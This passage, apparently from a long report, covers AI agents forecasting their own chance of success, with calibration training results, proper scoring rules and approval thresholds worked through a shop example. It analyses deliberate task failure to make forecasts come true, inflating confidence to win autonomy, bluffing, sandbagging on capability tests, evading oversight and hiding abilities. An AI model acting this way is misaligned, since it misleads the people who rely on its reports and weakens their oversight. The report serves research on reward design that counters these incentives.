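The third column shows that the second could be misleading. Failing attempts tend to run longer, so a late step probably belongs to a failure, and the step number alone can help predict the outcome. In two of the three environments, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output beat the trained forecasts. The last column removes whatever those two numbers can explain. The same adjustment lowered the untrained agent's forecasts to between 0.48 and 0.53, so training did teach the agent something beyond its position in the attempt. The WebShop figures are based on only about 20 successful steps.

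Hathidara also tried six formulas for the forecasting reward on WebShop. Training with them produced statistically indistinguishable AUROCs, from 0.82 to 0.88, while training without any forecasting reward reached only 0.56. One of the six was the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which isn't a proper scoring rule. It may be a bad choice despite its similar AUROC, because AUROC wouldn't reveal an agent that had learned to exaggerate all its forecasts.

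The second set of experiments trained a live agent on its own attempts in ALFWorld, six per task, using four variants of the Brier reward. The calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.25 to between 0.04 and 0.05. Success rates stayed at about 20%.

Much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, since failed ones last longer, but the untrained agent's forecasts averaged 48%. An agent that always forecast 5.7% would have a calibration error of almost zero and a Brier score of 0.054 (0.057 × 0.943), about as good as the worst trained agent. Among the first three steps of attempts, 20% belonged to successful ones. On these steps, the trained agents had Brier scores of 0.14 to 0.16, compared with 0.16 for always forecasting 20%.

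The forecasts also became better at separating successful attempts from failed ones, though this improvement was smaller. In the first three steps, where counting steps doesn't help predict success, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A control agent rewarded only for the format of its forecasts reached 0.71. Among the tenth of these early steps with the most confident forecasts, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

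These experiments were small, with one training run for each version of the reward. A model twice the size improved, but the gain could be due to chance, and on the live shopping site the agent succeeded too rarely to test the forecasts. A live household run took only about eight hours on one graphics processor, so a team that runs its own open model could try the method on its own kind of work.

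### Which task will fail, and which attempt

An agent could get a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks or by noticing that a particular attempt is going badly. Hathidara measured the first ability by giving every step of a task the agent's average forecast for that task, so that only differences between tasks counted. He measured the second by comparing successful attempts only with failed attempts at the same task.

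| AUROC in live household tasks | Untrained | Trained, four versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All comparisons, first step | 0.56 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| All comparisons, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Between attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

The agent was far better at predicting which tasks it would fail than which individual attempts would fail. Training didn't measurably improve its predictions about attempts, and did little to improve those about tasks once the agent had seen a few results. Training mainly made the task forecasts informative earlier. In a test with randomness switched off, the untrained agent forecast exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. The trained agents could already partly sort the tasks by their chance of success at that step, after choosing an action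 but before seeing its effect.

The training method helps explain this. When all six attempts at a task fail, every forecast is labeled 0, even at the first step, and the agent learns to associate the task with failure. It can learn to tell successful attempts from failed ones only on tasks with mixed results, and only 15 to 20 of the 128 test tasks had mixed results. TextWorld was a partial exception, because the agent clearly improved at telling attempts apart during the first three steps. But its AUROC there was still only 0.51 after training, and comparison with the control did not establish that the forecasting reward caused the gain.

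*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (EsfandyariDoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found the same divide in much larger records. In its example, an agent solved one software task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A forecaster that gives every attempt at the first task a 90% chance of success, and every attempt at the second a 10% chance, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives all ten attempts the same probability.

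EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues studied 67,074 attempts at coding tasks by one large open model. A forecaster that used only the model's failure rate in its other attempts at the same task reached an AUROC of 0.97. When they compared attempts at the same task, forecasts based on the first two to twenty turns scored between 0.49 and 0.50, which is about chance. For three weaker models, such forecasts improved from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty.

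An advance declaration depends on recognising hard tasks, because before the agent starts on the refund calculation there is no attempt to judge. If 80 of every 100 attempts would succeed, the best possible forecast is 80%, and the team can use it to decide whether to supervise the agent or call a developer. Recognising a bad attempt is useful later, for deciding whether to stop the agent. In simulations with recorded attempts, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues found that stopping attempts early increased the number of tasks solved on a fixed budget only once the AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93, and no early forecast came close to that range.

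It is less clear that the agent itself has to make the forecast. Hathidara did not compare the trained agent with a record of success rates by type of task, so the agent may have learned little more than such a record would show. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues cite a separate statistical model that reached an AUROC of 0.84 on new coding tasks without data from the agent's work on them, and 0.79 from the problem descriptions alone. Their own simple models, which used the description and the project name, reached only about 0.6. A developer should therefore compare a trained agent's forecasts with those of an outside predictor given the same task description and code.

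### Confident errors

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. The study used ten small open models and five sets of multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering each question, the model forecast its accuracy, measured as the probability it gave to the correct option. The test questions came from topics absent from the training questions.

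Training appeared to work very well. The average correlation between forecast and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, but the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the researchers read the later forecasts from the model's internal activations instead of its words. The errors also followed a pattern, with high forecasts on many medical questions where a model reliably chose the same wrong option.

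The forecasts there tracked consistency, meaning how far the model concentrates its probability on one option. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 on Yax and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the favoured option is right. Its accuracy is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it is wrong. For one model tested on medicine, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, the same model's forecasts correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

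The difference seems to depend on how close the test questions are to the training questions. The arithmetic test topics resembled the training topics, whereas ophthalmology isn't much like the rest of medicine. The arithmetic-trained models' forecasts of their accuracy in science and medicine also tracked consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the forecasts tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to anything in the training set.

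Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model answer similar questions. The model can read its consistency from its own internal state on any question, so this signal transfers to new subjects. Consistency is often a good guide to accuracy because a competent model is usually consistent when it is right, but it fails when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

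If the shop's agent wrongly believes that discounts are always shared equally, it will write the same wrong refund calculation in every attempt, and a forecast based on consistency will be high. If the agent had practised on many such calculations, it could have learned that it tends to get them wrong. The shop should therefore trust a trained agent's forecasts more for routine work than for anything specific to its business.

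The result may not carry over to agents. The models answered without reasoning and had no way to check their answers. A coding agent can read the discount code before forecasting and may discover that its belief is false. But reading won't help if the rule isn't written down anywhere.

### When failing on purpose pays

The Brier score rewards honesty on the assumption that the forecaster can't change the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. The assumption is reasonable for weather forecasters, but an agent can always forecast a 0% chance of success and then fail the task on purpose, which makes the forecast perfectly accurate.

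Whether this pays depends on how much weight the developer gives to forecasting. Let the total reward be

*Y* + *w*(1 − (*c* − *Y*)²),

where *w* is the weight on the forecast. An agent that tries its best, and honestly forecasts its chance of success *p*, expects *p* + *w*(1 − *p*(1 − *p*)). An agent that forecasts 0% and fails on purpose gets exactly *w*. Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from failing on purpose:

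*p*(*w*(1 − *p*) − 1).

This is positive when *w*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1. With a weight of 1 or less that can't happen, since 1 − *p* is never more than 1. With a higher weight, failing on purpose pays for every task whose chance of success is below 1 − 1/*w*. Take the conversion of the old refund records, where the agent's chance is 60%:

| Weight on the forecast | Tries, and forecasts 60% | Fails on purpose, and forecasts 0% |
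| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 + 0.76 = 1.36 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.60 + 3.04 = 3.64 | 4.00 |

At a weight of 4, the agent scores higher by forecasting 0% and deliberately failing whenever its chance of success is below 75%. It would still try the refund calculation, where its chance is 80%, because trying is worth 4.16. Calibration measures wouldn't detect the problem, because every forecast of 0% would come true.

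RLCR uses a weight of 1, and Damani and colleagues prove that at this weight the agent always does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Tan, Lin and colleagues call the deliberate failures "confidence reward hacking" and reach the same limit of 1 for the Brier score in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). No weight is safe for every task under the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, because its penalties have no upper limit. With a weight of 1 and a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns −0.30 on average under that score, while failing on purpose with a forecast near 0% earns about 0.

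Models do learn to do this. Li and colleagues first trained a model to answer correctly, then rewarded it only for its forecasts, which is like making *w* infinitely large. Its answers became much shorter while its forecasting reward rose. When asked for the value of *x* that makes two simple vectors parallel, it gave a confidence of 0.003 and wrote that it needed more context. Tan and colleagues report that models can also learn to fail only on selected questions under unsafe rewards.

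Li and colleagues' solution is to reward the forecast and the answer separately. They apply the forecasting reward only to the tokens that state the forecast and the correctness reward only to the tokens that answer the question, so the model isn't rewarded for choosing a bad answer to make its forecast accurate. Compared with one combined reward, this raised the AUROC on programming problems from 0.52 to 0.74 but lowered accuracy in mathematics by about 3 points.

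When a declaration has several parts, each part should earn its own point for success. Otherwise, a forecasting weight that looks safe can reward deliberate failure. Suppose a developer gives 1 point if the shop's whole job succeeds, plus a forecasting reward with a weight of 1 for each of the six parts. The job has only a 9% chance of success, so an agent that fails the record conversion on purpose loses 0.09 points on average. But it gains 0.24 points (0.6 × 0.4) in expected forecasting reward for that part.

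A forecast can also change the outcome, because people act on it. Suppose the agent would get a part right 90% of the time alone, and a supervisor would catch and correct 80% of its failures, raising the success rate to 98%. If the agent forecasts 90%, the team supervises it, and the forecast is too low because 98% of such parts succeed. If it forecasts 98%, the team lets it work alone, and the forecast is too high because only 90% succeed.

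In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasts that influence what they predict. They show that when there are two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a suitable scoring rule can make the report that scores best arbitrarily close to a forecast that stays accurate after it is made. No such forecast exists in the example, because the outcome jumps at the approval threshold. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that ordinary proper rules can even reward a forecaster for manipulating the outcome. The shop avoids most of these problems by counting a part as a success only if the reviewer finds nothing to correct. The forecast is then about the agent's own work, whether or not anyone supervises it. Developers should label training attempts the same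 way, judging the agent's work as it was before any human corrections.

A developer choosing among the safe rewards can still decide which mistakes to punish more. Tan and colleagues describe a range of rewards that always favor honesty but penalize forecasting too high and too low differently. One of them gives *c* for a success and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a failure, where *c* is the forecast. If the true chance is 85%, a forecast of 98% scores 0.17 points less on average than an honest one, while a forecast of 72%, which is equally far off, scores only 0.04 less. In their experiments, models trained with such rewards tended to err on the side with the lower penalty. A heavier penalty for forecasting too high would suit the shop, where a forecast of 98% for a part with an 85% chance means that nobody watches it. A separate reward for working unsupervised would encourage forecasts that are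 too high, however carefully the developer had chosen the forecasting reward.

### The danger of accurate self-knowledge

*Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* warns that knowing its own abilities well would also help an agent that somebody misuses or that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such an agent could take on only the work it can profit from, judge which attempts to evade oversight would succeed, or control exactly how badly it scores on a test of dangerous abilities.

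Overconfidence currently makes it harder for models to underperform on purpose without being noticed. The researchers used models' forecasts to simulate what would happen if each model deliberately failed some coding problems to match GPT-4.1's score. Claude Opus 4 would have scored well below GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, because it also failed problems it had expected to solve. A score that low would make an evaluator suspicious. An agent with accurate forecasts could come much closer to its target.

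The same post gives a reason not to rely on overconfidence as a safeguard. Anyone with a record of a model's results can correct its forecasts from outside, as the shop does. GPT-4.1's forecasts became profitable this way without training. Leaving agents overconfident therefore does little to stop people who misuse them, and it makes declarations worse for everyone else.

This reply is weaker for an agent acting against its developers' wishes, because it might have nobody to correct its forecasts. It might work out the correction itself, from feedback or from published research on overconfident models. But training can also improve how well an agent sorts tasks by its likelihood of success, which a correction curve can't do.

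A developer could reduce the risk by keeping the forecaster separate from the agent. Yax and colleagues trained their forecasts into a removable add-on and left the original model unchanged, so the model that does the work can run without the extra self-knowledge. Another option is a second model that reads only the task, which Li and colleagues tested as a comparison. On mathematics, which it was trained on, the second model reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.71 for the model that forecast its own success. On programming problems it fell to 0.55, compared with 0.72, so a separate forecaster of this kind would need training on the work it is meant to judge.

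## Why an agent rewarded for autonomy overstates its reliability

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only if the forecaster cares about nothing except the score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies a forecaster who also cares what people do with the forecast. For example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park, but will rent a banquet hall if the chance of rain is above some threshold. She pays the forecaster for accuracy, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if she rents it. When the chance of rain is just below the threshold, the forecaster can report a slightly higher number, lose a little accuracy and gain the kickback.

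An agent declaring what it can do alone has a conflict of interest if its training rewards it for working alone. If it gets credit for tasks it finishes alone and none for tasks it passes to a person, it needs permission to work alone to get that credit. Training makes well-rewarded outputs more likely, and some forecasts of the agent's reliability lead to more reward because they win that permission. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend it and the agent neither wants autonomy nor calculates anything.

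### How much it pays to overstate

Let *p* be the agent's true chance of completing a part and *r* the forecast it reports. Let β be the weight on the Brier score in the agent's reward, γ the value of approval to the agent, and *q*(*r*) the probability that the team approves a forecast of *r*. Leaving out a term that the forecast can't affect, the agent's expected reward is

γ*q*(*r*) − β(*r* − *p*)².

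Under one possible rule, approval rises linearly with the forecast, so an agent that reports 80% has an 80% chance of being allowed to work alone. Then *q*(*r*) = *r*. Raising the forecast slightly gains γ per unit and costs 2β(*r* − *p*) per unit, and the two balance when

*r* = *p* + γ/(2β).

If γ is a hundredth of β, every forecast is half a percentage point too high, except where it is capped at 100%. A team that knew this could correct the forecasts by subtracting half a point. But the rule would still be useless to the shop, because a part with a 30% chance of success would go unwatched about 30% of the time.

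The shop uses a fixed bar instead, which we can call *t*. An agent below the bar gains nothing by moving only part of the way, so it either reports *p* or jumps to *t*. Jumping gains γ and costs β(*t* − *p*)², so it pays when

*t* − *p* < √(γ/β).

With γ/β = 0.01, the square root is 0.1, so the agent reports exactly *t* for every part whose true chance is less than 10 percentage points below *t*. The same reward raised forecasts by half a point under the linear rule, but here it raises some of them by almost 10 points.

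Suppose the forecasts in the shop's declaration are accurate and match what the agent believes. The next table gives the value of γ/β above which the agent would do better to claim 97.5%, the shop's threshold for working alone. The last column gives the extra expected cost to the shop compared with using the right label.

| Part | True chance | Claiming 97.5% pays if γ/β is above | Extra cost to the shop |
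| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order form | 97% | 0.000025 | $4 |
| Tests for existing code | 95% | 0.000625 | $20 |
| Refund calculation | 80% | 0.031 | $140 |
| Payment connection | 70% | 0.076 | $220 |
| Old refund records | 60% | 0.141 | $320 |
| Foreign currencies | 30% | 0.456 | $620 |

At γ/β = 0.01, the agent overstates its chances on the order form and the tests, which costs the shop $24 on average. Boutilier notes more generally that the temptation to misreport is greatest near the boundary between two decisions, where the decision-maker is almost indifferent and a false report does little harm.

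Larger rewards are more of a problem. Suppose success earns the agent 1 point, but only on parts it does alone, and the weight on the Brier score is also 1. Approval for a part then adds *p* points on average. For the refund calculation, approval adds 0.80 points, while claiming 97.5% loses the agent 0.031. The agent would therefore declare 97.5% for five of the six parts. The exception is the currency rules, where approval adds 0.30 points but the claim loses 0.456. With this declaration, mistakes would cost the shop $704 on average.

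Keeping the bar secret reduces the incentive to overstate but doesn't remove it, as Boutilier notes. If the agent thinks the bar is equally likely to be anywhere between 90% and 100%, each extra point on a forecast in that range adds 10 points to its chance of approval. That is ten times the increase under the linear rule, so the agent's best overstatement is also ten times as large. At γ/β = 0.01, the agent would report 97% for a part with a 92% chance.

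### Three compromises

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do et al., 2026) describes a conflict between three goals. A helpful agent chooses the best action for the task, a calibrated agent reports its true chance of success, and an autonomous agent acts without asking for approval. The paper proves that no agent can fully achieve all three if, on some tasks, even its best action has a chance of success below the bar.

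The refund calculation is such a task, with a true chance of success of 80% and a bar of 97.5%. The agent can give up autonomy by forecasting 80% and working under supervision. It can give up calibration by forecasting 97.5% and working alone. Or it can give up some helpfulness by doing an easier task, such as a calculation that handles only items bought without a discount, which it could honestly forecast at 98% and do alone. The shop's form makes this last option harder because the team defines each part.

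The proof needs little more than this example. A calibrated agent must forecast 80%, and the bar blocks that forecast. By itself, the theorem nearly restates the purpose of the bar, which is to stop the agent from acting alone on such tasks. The incentive matters more, because an agent rewarded for both accuracy and autonomy will inflate its forecast instead of asking permission whenever the bar is close enough to its honest forecast.

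The theorem assumes that the team sees the forecast and the outcome but not the true chance of success. It also requires the forecast to be right for each task separately. Without that requirement, an agent with an average success rate of 98% could achieve all three goals by forecasting 98% for every task. The results on inflation assume that the agent can choose its forecast but not its action. Lovén and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent can change both, as it does when it picks an easier task without telling the team.

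Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions, both of which give up autonomy on the hard tasks to protect the other two goals. One is commitment, in which the team decides in advance which kinds of task the agent may do alone, a competent person does the rest, and some mechanism blocks any departure from the plan. They assume this mechanism exists, and without it the agent still gains by overstating its reliability.

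The other is to have one model do the work and another, the critic, forecast whether it will succeed. The critic is rewarded only for accuracy, so inflating its forecasts doesn't raise its reward. But it needs as much information about the worker's chances as the worker has, and Li and colleagues' separate forecaster did poorly on work it hadn't trained on. The critic's errors also matter more for safety than for its score, because small errors hardly affect its calibration but let a proportional share of unsuitable tasks past the threshold.

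Separating the roles doesn't eliminate ordinary overconfidence, which Kaddour and colleagues found even in agents that would not be doing the work. A second copy of the shop's agent would also be a poor critic because it would have learned to forecast under the same rewards as the first.

### Selecting answers for accuracy and autonomy

Lovén and colleagues tested the incentive with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 100 tasks in arithmetic, factual recall and programming. They sampled up to 32 answers to each task and gave each answer a confidence score based on the average probability the model had assigned to its words. A program then picked the answer with the highest reward, which was the Brier reward for its confidence plus a bonus if the confidence reached the bar. They tested 540 configurations, combining six settings for the number of answers, six bonus sizes, three levels for the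 bar and five random seeds.

Without a bonus, picking from 32 answers halved the Brier score compared with taking a single answer. With a bonus weighted four times as heavily as accuracy, the Brier score was 41% worse than with no bonus. The picked answers also clustered just above the bar. With the bar at 70%, on tasks where the model's success rate was below 70%, 66% of the picked answers had confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% when the program picked at random. The inflation grew with the bonus until the bonus had about the same weight as accuracy, then levelled off, as the formula predicts, because no forecast has to rise beyond the bar. Two other small models, Gemma 2 and Yi, gave the same results on all five predictions tested.

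The experiment is weak evidence about models trained in practice, because the researchers didn't train one. They used a program with access to the correct answers to select among an unchanged model's answers. A program that rewards confidence above 70% will pick more answers above 70%. The confidence scores also weren't forecasts the model had stated. In an earlier version that asked the model to state its confidence in words, 93% of the selected answers came with 100% confidence and the rest with 95%, so there was almost no variation to select on.

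In theory, training should have a similar effect. An agent's forecasts vary from attempt to attempt. Suppose they vary evenly around a true chance of 95%, and approval requires a forecast of at least 97.5%. A forecast 3 points too high is as inaccurate as one 3 points too low, but only the high one wins approval, so training pushes the average forecast up. Lovén and colleagues prove this for the Brier score when the variation is symmetric and bell-shaped.

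However, if an honest agent's forecasts never vary enough to cross the bar for autonomy, it stays honest under training, because a small overstatement makes its forecasts less accurate without earning it more autonomy. This may protect an agent that was well calibrated before being rewarded for autonomy. But most agents start out overconfident, so many of their forecasts would already be over the bar.

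### Raising the bar

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, accept that agents will overstate and choose a bar that allows for it. The team begins with its break-even chance, above which it wants the agent to work alone. It then raises the bar until an agent exactly at break-even would lose as much accuracy by claiming to reach the bar as it would gain from approval. Under the Brier score,

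bar = break-even chance + √(γ/β).

With a break-even chance of 80% and γ/β = 0.01, the bar is 90%. Measured in units of β, approval is worth 0.01:

| True chance | Cost of claiming 90% | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 0.0225 | 75% | not approved |
| 78% | 0.0144 | 78% | not approved |
| 82% | 0.0064 | 90% | approved |
| 88% | 0.0004 | 90% | approved |
| 93% | none needed | 93% | approved |

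The agent gets approval for every part with a true chance of success above 80% and for none below it, just as it would if it had been honest. If the team had left the bar at 80%, the agent would also have gotten approval for parts with true chances between 70% and 80%.

The right bar doesn't depend on how common the risky parts are, and it can be gradual. In this example, the team could approve nothing below 85%, approve everything from 90% up, and decide at random in between, with the chance of approval rising steadily. If the chance rose more gradually than that, the team would misjudge some parts.

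Raising the bar for approval corrects the approvals, but the forecasts stay inflated. A part forecast at 90% could now have a true chance of success anywhere from 80% to 90%, and no correction curve can distinguish between parts with the same forecast. This matters if someone uses the forecasts for another purpose. For example, if six independent parts each have an 82% chance of success, all six will succeed 30% of the time, but forecasts of 90% would suggest 53%.

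The team also has to know γ/β, which depends on how another company trained the agent. If the real value is 0.04 instead of 0.01, the agent will claim 90% for every part with a true chance above 70%. The team might not notice, because if the true chances of these parts are spread evenly between 70% and 90%, forecasts of 90% will come true 80% of the time. That matches the break-even chance, so the record looks acceptable even though half of the parts should not have been approved.

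### Too little room below 100%

The shop's break-even chance for working alone is 97.5%, so it can raise the approval threshold by at most 2.5 percentage points. Under the Brier score, this is enough only if √(γ/β) is at most 0.025, so the weight on the forecast (β) must be at least 1,600 times the value of approval (γ). But too large a weight would give the agent a reason to fail on purpose. If success earns 1 point, the weight can safely be no more than 1, so approval can be worth no more than 0.000625 points.

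With γ/β at 0.01, even a bar of 100% would be too low, because the agent would claim 100% for every part with a true chance above 90%. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the team can still avoid approving parts with a true chance below 97.5% if it approves only some forecasts of 100%, chosen at random. In this case it could approve one in 16, which would make a claim of 100% worth 0.000625 to the agent on average. But the team would then have to supervise 15 of every 16 parts that it would rather leave unsupervised.

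A logarithmic score avoids the limit in theory. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a forecast of 100% carries an infinite penalty if the part fails. There is therefore always a forecast below 100% that is costly enough to serve as the bar. For a break-even chance *p*, the bar *r* is the solution above *p* of

*p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)) = γ/β.

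With *p* at 97.5% and γ/β at 0.01, the bar is about 99.1%. With γ/β at 0.1, it is about 99.98%. (The two scores use different scales, so the same γ/β doesn't represent the same incentive under both.)

In practice, the logarithmic score may not help the shop much. If the agent gives whole percentages and the developer doesn't allow 100%, its highest forecast is 99%, and the forecast can't rise any further once γ/β reaches about 0.008. A developer who caps the penalty to keep training stable also brings back a limit, but an uncapped penalty can reward deliberate failure at any weight.

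The shop would gain more by making failures cheaper. If the team can cut the cost of an uncaught failure from $1,000 to $100, the break-even chance falls to 75%. That leaves the bar 25 points of room below 100%, and the Brier score then works for a γ/β of up to 0.0625, a hundred times the limit at $1,000.

### Taking away the benefit

Boutilier's own solution is a compensation rule, which deducts the expert's benefit from her pay. The mayor would subtract the value of the kickback whenever she rents the hall, so the forecaster could gain only by being accurate. A developer could subtract γ whenever the agent works alone. This would just cancel out any bonus the developer had added for autonomy, so the deduction is more useful when the benefit is a side effect, such as credit for finishing tasks. The shop can't do this, because its agent's rewards were fixed during training.

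The deduction has to be accurate. Suppose approval is worth 0.01 in units of β and the developer deducts 0.0095. The agent still gains 0.0005 from approval, so it benefits from overstating its reliability on parts within about 2.2 percentage points of the threshold (the square root of 0.0005 is about 0.022). At a threshold of 97.5%, that would include the order form. If the developer deducts too much, the agent benefits from understating its reliability instead.

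Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested the rule on language models. Six agents each found material to answer a web query, and a coordinator used material from the two that stated the highest confidence. The researchers kept each agent's material and initial confidence fixed, then asked it to restate its confidence under different rewards. When agents were rewarded for being chosen, average confidence was 22 points higher than under a neutral request, and 96% of the agents that could gain by crossing the cut-off for selection did so. Adding a Brier reward, which is a proper scoring rule, reduced the rise to 7 points, but 52% still crossed the cut-off. The formula for a fixed bar predicts this partial reduction.

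In another test, the agents could look up the expected reward for each forecast they might give. With the Brier reward alone, 75% crossed the cut-off, compared with only 2% when Boutilier's deduction was added. But in simulations, the method led to the same choice of agents as honest reports every time only if the deduction was exact. When the estimated benefit was off by 5%, the choices matched only about 15% of the time.

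### Overstating and ordinary overconfidence

High forecasts don't prove that an incentive led an agent to overstate its reliability. The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were very overconfident even though nothing depended on their forecasts. To isolate the effect of an incentive, researchers have to compare the same model's forecasts with and without one.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do a task herself or pay an AI agent a fee to try it. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails, so its only reason for restraint is that the user may not hire it again. The paper proves that honest reporting cannot last in a two-round version of the game. If the user expected honesty, she would put a failure down to bad luck, so bluffing would not hurt the agent's chance of being hired again.

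A language model then played the agent. In one version, it was told its true chance of success on each task, so it had no reason to misjudge its ability. It claimed high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail.

In another version, the model had to judge its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions:

| | Asked directly | In the game |
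| --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 19 points |
| Gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers | 29 points | 14 points |
| Accuracy when confidence was 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

About half of the overconfidence in the game was therefore present without the incentive. The incentive also made the model's confidence much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who believed the bluffing agent's reports in the first version would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, 71% of that loss would remain.

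The model got no reward for accuracy in this game, so declarations scored with a proper scoring rule should be more accurate. The results still show that a model can knowingly exaggerate when it has something to gain.

### Whether deployed agents do this

Some systems already in use could give agents an incentive to overstate their reliability. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes agents whose answers take effect without review if their confidence is above a threshold, and notes that some practitioners use the model's own stated confidence. However, a threshold alone doesn't reward the agent for passing it.

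In both experiments, the researchers told the models what they could gain. Models may be much worse at working this out themselves. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose how to report the factors behind an answer. When they were given the expected reward for each option, they almost always chose the one with the highest reward, whether or not it was truthful. When they had to work out the rewards from a description of the rules, they followed the incentive much less reliably. The steady confidence scores in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* are weaker evidence of the same kind, because that test didn't reward high confidence. An agent that only reads about the shop's 97.5% threshold might therefore not overstate its reliability at all.

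An agent could also have learned in training to overstate its reliability, even if the prompt offers no reward for it. This would be hard to distinguish from more innocent habits, such as stating high confidence whenever it is ready to commit to an answer. In an experiment from *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, adjusting an internal signal linked to stated confidence in Google's Gemma 4 also changed the model's later decisions to abstain. An agent with this habit could forecast a high chance of success for whatever it was inclined to do, even if it had never been rewarded for getting approval.

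The evidence that models overstate to gain something comes from laboratory games with stated rewards. There is no direct evidence yet that deployed agents inflate their forecasts to gain autonomy, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of a deployed agent's forecasts with and without autonomy at stake.

The shop could run a small comparison itself by asking the agent to forecast the same parts in separate conversations, telling it in some that it may work alone if its forecast is at least 90% and in others that it needs 97.5%. Ordinary overconfidence shouldn't depend on the threshold, but an agent aiming for approval should give more forecasts at or just above whichever threshold it sees. The comparison doesn't require any finished parts, whereas detecting a small inflation from results takes many outcomes. But it would miss an agent that had learned in training to give high forecasts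 everywhere, because its forecasts would be the same under both thresholds.

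## Why an agent may understate its ability, and how trials of declined work reveal it

An agent can also understate its chance of success. Suppose it has an 80% chance of getting the refund calculation right but reports 60%. The shop then pays a developer $80 for a part that would have cost $60 under supervision, and loses $20. On any one part, understating costs the shop less than overstating, because an unnecessary handover wastes at most the developer's $80, while an agent that overstates its chances on the currency rules costs the shop $620. But the shop tends to discover an overstatement when the work fails. Since an understatement causes no failure, the shop could keep losing $20 on every similar part without noticing.

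An agent may understate its chances of success because it misjudges itself, because its training penalized failure more than refusal, or because it is hiding an ability.

### Honest underconfidence

Most of the agents in the studies so far were overconfident, though Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 tended to underrate work they had already done. An informal test from March 2026 found that an agent underestimated itself much more before starting the work. The tester asked Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply twelve pairs of numbers, ranging from three digits each to 14 digits each, without code or a calculator. Claude had to state its confidence in each problem before solving them all. It gave 92% for the smallest problem, 15% for six-digit numbers and less than 0.5% from eight digits upwards. It solved the first four and gave up on the other eight.

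The tester then changed the prompt to tell Claude that another copy had solved all twelve problems, demand full effort on every problem, and require two methods whose answers had to match. This time Claude solved all twelve, including problems it had given itself less than a 1% chance of solving. GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 were also far too pessimistic about the largest problems.

This is weak evidence. The tester, who had no research training, ran each version four times, discarded one run as an outlier and averaged the other three. GPT and Gemini often answered the hard problems without showing any steps, so they may have run code that the tester couldn't see. Long multiplication is also an unusual task, because an agent with the right method only has to carry out every step and check the result.

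The low forecasts were also partly correct, because under the plain prompt Claude gave up on the large problems and so failed at them. A low forecast can be self-fulfilling. The forecast also depends on how the agent expects to work, so the shop's form should state how much time the agent will have and whether it may run tests and check its own results.

Claude's confidence also depended on whether it expected to do the work. It gave itself a 0.1% chance of correctly multiplying two nine-digit numbers when the tester asked only for its confidence, and 15% to 25% when the prompt also told it to prove it could. Nobody seems to have tested whether coding agents behave similarly. If they do, the shop would get better forecasts by telling the agent that it may have to attempt any part of the task.

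### Training that punishes failure more than refusal

Suppose an agent's training gives it 1 point for completing a part, deducts 4 for failing, and gives 0 for handing it over. If its chance of success is *p*, attempting the part earns *p* − 4(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 80%. The shop wants the agent to work under supervision once its chance of success reaches 70%. For a part with a 75% chance, the agent would lose a quarter of a point on average by trying, so it scores better by reporting 69% and leaving the part to a developer.

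A reward for accurate forecasts would normally discourage an agent from understating its ability, though only slightly. Under a Brier score with a weight of 1, reporting 69% instead of 75% lowers the agent's expected reward by just 0.0036 points. Here the agent loses nothing, because once the developer takes over, nobody learns whether the agent would have succeeded, so the forecast can't be scored.

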